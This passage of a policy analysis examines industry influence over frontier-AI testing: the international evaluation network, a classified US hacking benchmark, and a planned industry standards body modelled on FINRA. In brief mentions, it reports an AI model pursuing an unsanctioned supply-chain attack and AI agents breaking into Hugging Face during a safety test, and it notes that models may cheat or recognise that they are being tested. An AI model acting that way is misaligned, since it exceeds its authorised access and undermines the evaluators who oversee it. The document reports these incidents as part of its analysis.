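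The head start therefore probably influenced the choice of risks and left companies largely free to set the thresholds. It did not prevent changes, such as the EU's rule on manipulation. Nor does it explain why California dropped independent audits from its bill in an attempt to satisfy opponents. That was ordinary lobbying, which could have happened whoever had written the first draft.

The small number of experts may also matter. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose report SB 53 drew on, and later joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. Both finished their work on that report before they moved, and neither move is evidence of bias. But if the same small group advises governments and works for developers, the result could be what James Kwak calls cultural capture, which can happen without lobbying.

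## Tests set by governments: the international network and the classified US benchmark

Company safety frameworks gave developers early influence over the law. Governments can avoid this by writing the tests themselves, and some now do. No AI company has a vote in the international network of government testing institutes or in the US government's classified test of hacking ability. But both still depend on developers handing over their models, and officials have included developers in discussions about how the testing should work.

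### From safety institutes to measurement science

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

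Members have compared methods and also tested AI together. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes how they tried out ways of testing AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which aimed to find better shared methods and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

The Network's first best practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), followed in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice tests.

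Some of the Network's advice prevents evaluators from publishing the luckiest of many results, which developers could do on Chatbot Arena. An evaluator who tries twenty wordings of a prompt should not report the best score from the same questions used to compare them, so the Network advises dividing the questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 72 to find the best prompt and settings, and 25 only for the final score.

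Evaluators should also record how much reasoning they allowed the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which provider's servers ran it. If one AI model grades another, people should check a sample of the grades. Evaluators should read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

This is all about the test method. The guidance doesn't list dangers that evaluators must cover or set a pass mark, and it leaves out how to interpret results. It also excludes several kinds of evaluation:

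- tests of AI agents;
- attempts to get around a model's safeguards;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task;
- tests that need specialists to judge whether a model performs at a professional level.

An evaluator could therefore follow all of the advice without finding out whether a model can break into a company's network. AISI's simulated attacks, Zero Energy and The Last Ones, both test agents. The Network explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will turn to agents next. None of this suggests that developers asked for the omissions.

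The Network advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences, because a technical fault can make a model perform worse than it should. This is a good way to find faults, but it could accidentally give developers some influence, since an evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the scores agree will end up confirming the developer's figure. Epoch AI's result for o3 on FrontierMath was useful because it differed from OpenAI's.

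### The US centre and its two jobs

The American member of the Network is a centre within NIST, the US standards institute, that has had three names. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a White House campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026).

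The centre has been renamed, but its role has changed less. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

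One office is therefore supposed to look for dangers in American companies' models and protect those companies from foreign rules. The administration gave it both jobs openly, so this is not capture. Still, staff who find a serious danger in an American model know that foreign regulators could use the finding to justify stricter rules.

The centre has considerably influenced the Network's guidance. It hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members discussed best practice with industry representatives. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests, and that the centre had worked "in close concert with industry". The July guidance builds on that draft, NIST AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers evaluators to it for details. Industry leaders and civil society groups also joined the Network's July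 meeting in Seoul.

Companies therefore had chances to influence the guidance, both through the American centre and at the Network's meetings. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting doesn't name the companies or record what they wanted, so outsiders can't trace any recommendation to them. The guidance's content gives little reason for suspicion, because rules against reporting lucky scores don't obviously favour developers.

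The next documents may be more contentious. CAISI has published a draft on uplift studies, one of the subjects the Network left out, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027. If the Network relies on this draft as it did on the earlier one, a comment to NIST could affect practice in all ten members. Industry wrote most of the identifiable comments in the consultations van der Ven studied, so anyone who wants strict uplift studies has good reason to comment.

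### Britain invites developers to help

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has started to work on how companies should develop advanced AI, as well as how evaluators should test it. On 22 September 2026 the British Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which explains that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

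AISI said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. It offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort and hoped the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards.

A good reason to involve developers is that outsiders are least able to see problems that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. But if developers supply the first drafts, they could gain the same head start they had with their safety frameworks. A public institute is better placed to prevent this than an industry association, because it could write the drafts itself and publish each version with a record of who asked for which change.

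### Seventeen days without early access

AISI cannot compel companies to share their models, and in September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had asked the two companies to withhold the models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

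The administration reversed its position in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

The dispute shows how fragile voluntary access is. It is not an example of companies manipulating a test, because the developers didn't start it. But a company that wanted to avoid an awkward result could also stop sharing its models, without changing the test.

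A committee of the British Parliament wants to end this dependence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's safety rules. It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. A law would help with companies that want to sell in Britain, but it would help less if Washington told an American company to do the opposite. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

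Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, since anyone can download them. A developer that keeps its weights private has far more control over when and under what conditions governments can test its model. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. The AI Security Institute tested the same model and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

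### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions concern only hacking ability. A model with enough of it becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order leaves the threshold to officials. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following process:

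1. A developer asks the government to assess a model, which may still be under development.
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether it is a covered frontier model. The director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
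5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Developers can decline to take part, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. It directed agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers".

An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The shorter period benefits developers, who can release their models sooner. The change and the benefit to developers are two of the four pieces of evidence needed to show capture. The other two would be evidence that developers brought about the change and evidence that testers missed dangers they would have found with more time.

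The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Congressional Research Service had already warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow or the review was too short.

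The administration has more influence over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. Officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. This may make developers more reluctant to refuse the administration's requests.

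This pressure reduces developers' control, but it doesn't create a public standard that applies equally to all of them. A separate plan for a public-private US regulator has stalled, so federal testing still depends on agreements and informal requests.

### What secrecy protects

One good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret is that its tasks might teach attackers something. Another is that developers could train their models on the tasks, and the Network's guidance also gives this reason for keeping questions or answers private.

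These reasons apply to the tasks more than to the rules around them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should publish enough for people to understand and trust their results. It would have them explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. The American test is much more secretive:

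| Decision | Under Executive Order 14409 | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers covered | Hacking ability only | The general subject |
| Pass mark | NSA director decides whether a model is covered | No threshold |
| Test method | Classified benchmark | Nothing |
| Who tests | Federal agencies | The agencies' names, but not how they divide the work |
| Access | Voluntary, up to 30 days | The order, but not the final framework |
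| Revision | Agencies "maintain" the benchmark | No timetable or procedure |

IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much officials will make public. The order also doesn't require agencies to report the results to Congress.

Secrecy protects a test from developers only if the test is kept secret from them too. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and developers were supposed to help design the framework, which the public cannot read. FrontierMath's problems were similarly hidden from most of the world but not from OpenAI.

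Developers might also work out the threshold from the government's answers. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, scored out of 100, that closely tracks the classified one. It submits a version of its model that scores 50 and learns that the model is not covered, so the threshold must be higher. It then submits one that scores 75, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after five answers the company knows the threshold to within about 3 points. It could then keep its model's score just below the threshold and avoid the review. Officials could prevent this by limiting submissions, but the order sets no limit.

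In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order does give several agencies a part in developing the benchmark, which may provide some internal checking, but they all answer to the same president.

Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since nobody can currently check why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

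The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was flawed. They could still catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deliberate manipulation.

Secrecy also makes it almost impossible for outsiders to prove or rule out capture, because they cannot see earlier drafts or who asked for changes. Members of Congress or an inspector with security clearance could examine these records without revealing the tasks to attackers. Officials could also publish some details at little risk, such as how many models they have assessed and when they last revised the benchmark.

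### Staff, computers and budgets

Public testers also need experts in advanced AI, many of whom have worked for developers. AISI has advertised that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector, which gives its staff a reason to move to a developer. AISI has also expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind. These connections could lead to cultural capture.

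So far, AISI's published work doesn't show it trying to please developers. In October it published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain. An institute that wanted to please developers would be unlikely to have publicised that, or OpenAI's results on Zero Energy. But outsiders cannot see whether AISI decided against testing something because a developer might object.

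It is harder to avoid depending on developers' computers. A closed model normally runs on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that this problem may be hard to detect from the overall results. Testers who can't inspect the servers have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the public will get. The version of Llama 4 tested on Chatbot Arena was not the one released to the public.

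Governments are more self-sufficient in testing software. AISI's free tool Inspect runs evaluations and records the results, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper for new evaluators to start. If everyone relied on it, an undetected fault could affect all their results, so some evaluators should keep alternatives such as Singapore's Moonshot.

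Government testers' funding affects how much they have to rely on developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for the benchmark. In 2025 CIO Dive reported concerns about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urged the administration and Congress to give NIST and its AI centre the resources they needed. Companies may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator, but they also benefit from testers who are competent enough to avoid false alarms.

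## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common safety standards for the most advanced AI models through a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They first wanted the US government to supervise it, but that plan stalled, and they now reportedly hope to launch SAFA without a supervisor by early 2027. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, SAFA would answer to nobody outside the industry.

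### From a supervised regulator to a private one

By mid-July 2026 the heads of all three companies had published plans for regulating frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, they all wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards and certify that developers met them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the three companies' leaders disagreed about the government's role. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the agency's first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded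 by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling them.

The White House considered a similar idea. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members.

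Accounts differ on why the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition may have reduced support for the order among officials. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

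Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly asked for some government role, and the reported opposition came from Meta and Nvidia. The three founders may benefit from the loss of government supervision, but this history makes it harder to argue that they captured the plan.

### What the companies have confirmed

The companies have confirmed very little about SAFA. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had also confirmed the talks. The discussions began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

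Almost everything else comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They are the source for SAFA's name, its launch date and the decision to proceed without government oversight. Other outlets repeated the story, so articles that agree on a detail may all depend on the same few people.

Who might lead the body is particularly uncertain. The working group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. But some of the people discussed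 had not yet heard from the group.

The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or published a charter by early December. The administration has made a separate agreement with a wider group of companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX in later reports) signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. It centres on independent audits and internal controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of it as "police yourselves", and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, had already raised the question of enforcement.

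On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and set the first deadlines. They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no clear penalties for missing a date. He adds that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that had already described its members' safety practices. The administration therefore has an industry body to work with even if SAFA does not open on time.

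### Where the founders could gain an advantage

SAFA would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and qualifying outside auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself.

For pre-release testing, the first draft of the standard matters most. The founders already test their own models, and the easiest standard for them to meet would be one that matches what they do now. They could also influence the result through details that few outsiders would question, such as how long testers get or how much computing power a model may use during a simulated attack. A founder could offer its existing procedure as a starting point and would not have to argue for a weak test.

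The companies' existing promises vary widely, so SAFA will have to decide which version to adopt. Stelling and colleagues found that combining the best existing commitments would produce a much stronger framework than the typical company's. SAFA could therefore make most companies' promises much stricter using only commitments that some company has already made. It could also choose wording that every founder already satisfies and still call it a common standard.

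Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. During one safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Other developers and the public needed to know about this, but a definition that covered only released products would leave it out. Reporting could also benefit the founders, who would learn about weaknesses in rival products if smaller developers had to describe their failures to a body staffed or advised by these larger competitors. SAFA could reduce this risk by having independent staff receive the reports and remove commercial details before sharing them.

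The rules on auditors could give the founders influence over who checks them. The White House agreement requires them to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before SAFA has decided what qualifies an auditor. They would have a reason to support criteria that their existing auditors meet. Reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing centre. Both are experts, but Barnes could be advising on rules for METR and its competitors. GFSI keeps certification bodies off its governing committee to avoid this kind of conflict.

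If SAFA ran its own tests, it would be grading the companies that created it. Some members of the working group think the government's centre may not have the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they want tests in addition to those it already runs. More testing would be useful, especially if the methods differ. But SAFA would have to keep some questions secret, and anyone from a founding company who saw them could give that company an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems because it had paid for them. A testing unit with its own staff, and a rule that no developer sees the questions, would help prevent similar access at SAFA.

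### Who would count as a frontier developer

SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to fall under its standards, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. This may be its most important reported power, because it determines which competitors have to bear the cost of meeting the standards.

The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations. SAFA would include them later if their models reached its threshold. Membership is undecided, so it isn't clear whether these developers could join before then or would get a vote once SAFA covered their models. Exemption would save Meta money at first, but it could also let the three founders write the rules before Meta has any say.

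Open-weight developers might not stay exempt for long. In the British AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, two open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If SAFA sets its threshold at the level the best closed models have reached when SAFA opens, and the gap stays the same, the best open-weight models will cross that threshold within seven months. Their developers will then have to follow rules designed for a different kind of product.

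For example, a standard might require developers to monitor how customers use a model and to withdraw it if they discover a serious danger. OpenAI can do this because its models run on servers it controls, but a developer that has published its weights can't do either, since anyone may have a copy. The requirement would effectively forbid open-weight releases above the threshold without mentioning them.

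Such a rule has a real safety justification, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and nobody can recall it. But the rule would also protect companies that sell access to closed models. A fairer standard would specify an outcome. It could require models to remain safe under realistic attack, and test each one in the form attackers could obtain. Testers would be free to modify an open-weight model, while for a closed model they would try to get around its safeguards or steal its weights. Some open-weight models would still fail, but because of a danger that testers had measured.

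A voluntary American body would also have little direct influence over Chinese developers. If they ignored SAFA, its members would bear costs that some competitors avoided. The founders might then ask governments or large customers to make the standards compulsory, or they might weaken the standards to keep up.

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams. A standard that requires extensive documentation or a large security department may change little for them but force a newcomer to hire dozens of people. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers in particular to help write the rules. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, because their models would never reach it. The barrier would matter most to the few companies close to catching up with the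 founders, which are also the most likely to threaten the founders' position.

### What SAFA leaves out of the FINRA model

FINRA was created in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes misconduct. Federal law gives it these powers and requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supervise it.

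| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government supervision | SEC reviews its rules and disciplinary decisions | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
| Board | More public than industry members | No published rules |
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | No published plan |
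| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No published powers |

These features limit the industry's control in different ways. FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, and outsiders can comment before the SEC decides. A firm cannot leave FINRA to escape a strict rule and still trade with the public. Small firms elect three of the board members, so the largest brokerages cannot fill every industry seat.

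Funding affects independence too. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can survive losing a dissatisfied member. If three companies paid equal shares of SAFA's budget, any one of them could remove a third of it by leaving. SAFA could protect itself by requiring members to commit funds for several years and by building a reserve.

The SEC's role also makes FINRA's punishments more legitimate. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. Expulsion would have closed the firm's business, and the court thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully do that without government review. SAFA would have no comparable power to remove a developer from the market. If its members tried to force a rival out by jointly refusing to deal with it, they could face an antitrust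 claim.

Without sanctions, companies may join for the reputation and change little. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code adopted by American chemical companies that had no outside audits or effective penalties at the time. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure, but the result does not support the idea that a shared promise is enough to change how companies behave.

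SAFA's standards might gain some legal force in California. Under SB 53, large developers' frameworks have to cover industry-consensus best practices, and a developer that wrote SAFA's standards into its framework could be fined for breaking them. This would provide some enforcement, but it would also let SAFA influence legal duties without any legislator voting on its text. A developer could still leave any standard it disliked out of its framework.

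### How well FINRA's model has worked

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, is an example of what can go wrong even with a government supervisor. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths in 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they examined.

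This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them would have paid an extra $125. Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to enforce its rules properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The case includes most of the evidence required for a convincing claim of capture: lax enforcement, dealers who profited, an official finding that they had influence, and investors who paid more.

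The NASD case supports two conclusions about SAFA. First, a supervisor would not guarantee honest tests, because federal supervision did not prevent the problem at NASD. But the supervisor could investigate and force NASD to change. Second, researchers could find the pattern because they had data on the dealers' quotes. If SAFA kept its test results private and had no supervisor, outsiders would have much more trouble finding a similar problem, and nobody would have the authority to correct it.

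FINRA's record since then is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at other firms in the industry. FINRA therefore left many repeat offenders in business. The study does not show whether a government agency would have done better. It relied on disciplinary records that FINRA makes public, and SAFA would help future researchers by publishing comparable records of failed tests and missed deadlines.

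### Rules for suppliers and rules for rivals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be writing rules for themselves and their rivals, whereas the retailers who founded GFSI wrote rules for their suppliers. The AI companies therefore stand to gain different things from a strict standard than the retailers did.

A supermarket wants safe food because it may be liable for what it sells, and it can pass much of the cost of a stricter rule to its suppliers. It also benefits from competition among many suppliers, which keeps prices down, though it may still accept the loss of small ones, as happened when Kenyan exporters dropped many of their growers. A developer, by contrast, pays for its own tests, loses sales when they delay a release, and benefits when a competitor leaves the market.

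Suppose one of the founding companies sells $5 million worth of access to a new model each day, and a newcomer sells $50,000 worth. A standards committee is considering two rules. One would require a large security and compliance department, which the founding companies already have. The other would make every developer delay release by 60 days while outsiders test the model.

| Proposed rule | Cost to each founder | Cost to the newcomer | Dangerous models caught |
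| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large compliance department | Nothing extra | $30 million a year | 1 in 10 |
| 60 days of outside testing | $300 million per release | $3 million per release | 6 in 10 |

A committee of founders that considered only profit would adopt the first rule and reject the second. The standard would then be too burdensome for the newcomer and too weak to catch most of the dangerous models. A committee of banks and hospitals that bought the models would probably choose the second rule. They would wait longer for a new model, but they would avoid more of the dangerous ones and could still buy from the newcomer.

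The $300 million figure probably exaggerates the founders' loss, because if all of them wait, most customers have nowhere better to go and will buy 60 days later. A company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival. A shared rule can therefore make companies willing to take a precaution that none would take alone. Concern about rivals already affects company policy, as OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards shows.

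But the argument works only if the important rivals follow the rule. With Meta and open-weight developers outside, customers could switch to their models during the 60 days if those models were good enough. The founders would then have a reason to shorten the wait or to bring the outsiders under the rule. Extending the rule could both improve safety and protect the founders' sales, so their motives would be very hard to judge from the outcome alone.

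The founding companies also have some interest in strict rules that would catch a careless rival, because a disaster caused by one company's model could frighten customers and bring severe regulation for the whole industry. This interest is strongest for accidents that are sudden, visible and easy to trace. It is weaker for harms that build up slowly or that nobody can attribute to a particular model, so a developer-led standard is more likely to neglect those.

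Large customers could bring SAFA closer to the food model. A government department or bank with enough buying power could refuse models that failed a test it considered important, much as Walmart used its power as a gatekeeper to change a fish-farming standard. But if customers demanded SAFA certification without asking how strict it was, they would make the founders' rules compulsory for everyone else. Walmart did something similar for GFSI when it required its suppliers to hold certificates, but the auditors did not inspect Walmart itself.

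### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that the realistic alternative to SAFA is a set of unrelated company policies rather than a strong federal regulator. Congress has moved slowly, the White House has dropped its own plan for now, and developers keep releasing more capable models. The founders know how to test these models and could start within months. A body that began with voluntary standards could gain government backing later, as Hassabis proposed, and by then it would have experienced staff and working tests.

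This is a good argument for starting, but it depends on a voluntary body making later regulation more likely, and the body could instead give politicians a reason to wait. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem. Supporters could reply that the White House asked the industry to agree first. They would be more convincing if SAFA's charter set a date for submitting to a public supervisor and gave outsiders a majority on the board until then.

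Stan reports that in September Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an alternative in which NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define levels of hazard and the safeguards required at each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. They would have six months to publish the levels. Independent examiners would then check the companies from the inside.

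Under this plan the government would decide what counts as dangerous, so developers could not keep a hazard out of the standard just because it was expensive for them. The strongest objection is that agencies may lack the staff and knowledge to write good tests, and would have to ask the same companies for help. The European committee writing standards for the AI Act missed its deadline by more than a year. The US government's hacking benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check its quality.

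That reply is a better argument for giving developers a technical role than for SAFA's reported structure. The government could ask SAFA to draft tests and still keep the power to choose which hazards to test for, approve the pass marks and reject a weak draft. The European Commission has a similar veto over industry-written standards, and the SEC has one over FINRA's rules. Such an arrangement need not slow SAFA much, because the government could let urgent changes take effect at once and review them afterwards.

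## Independent evaluators and competing certifiers as a safeguard

Someone has to run the tests and report the results honestly, no matter who writes the common standard. Even a strict test does little to constrain a developer that can choose and pay a tester who wants to be hired again. Auditors in that position gave superior ratings to food plants shortly before deadly outbreaks. Several proposals would therefore change who picks the tester and where the tester's pay comes from, and an experiment with Indian factories suggests that such changes can work.

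### Randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

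Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was usually less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. A random half of them got four changes at once:

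- The plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of each auditor's readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a recheck was 20% but not when it would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Ordinary auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on plants in the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the choice of auditors, made the difference.

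The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

### How far the result carries over to AI

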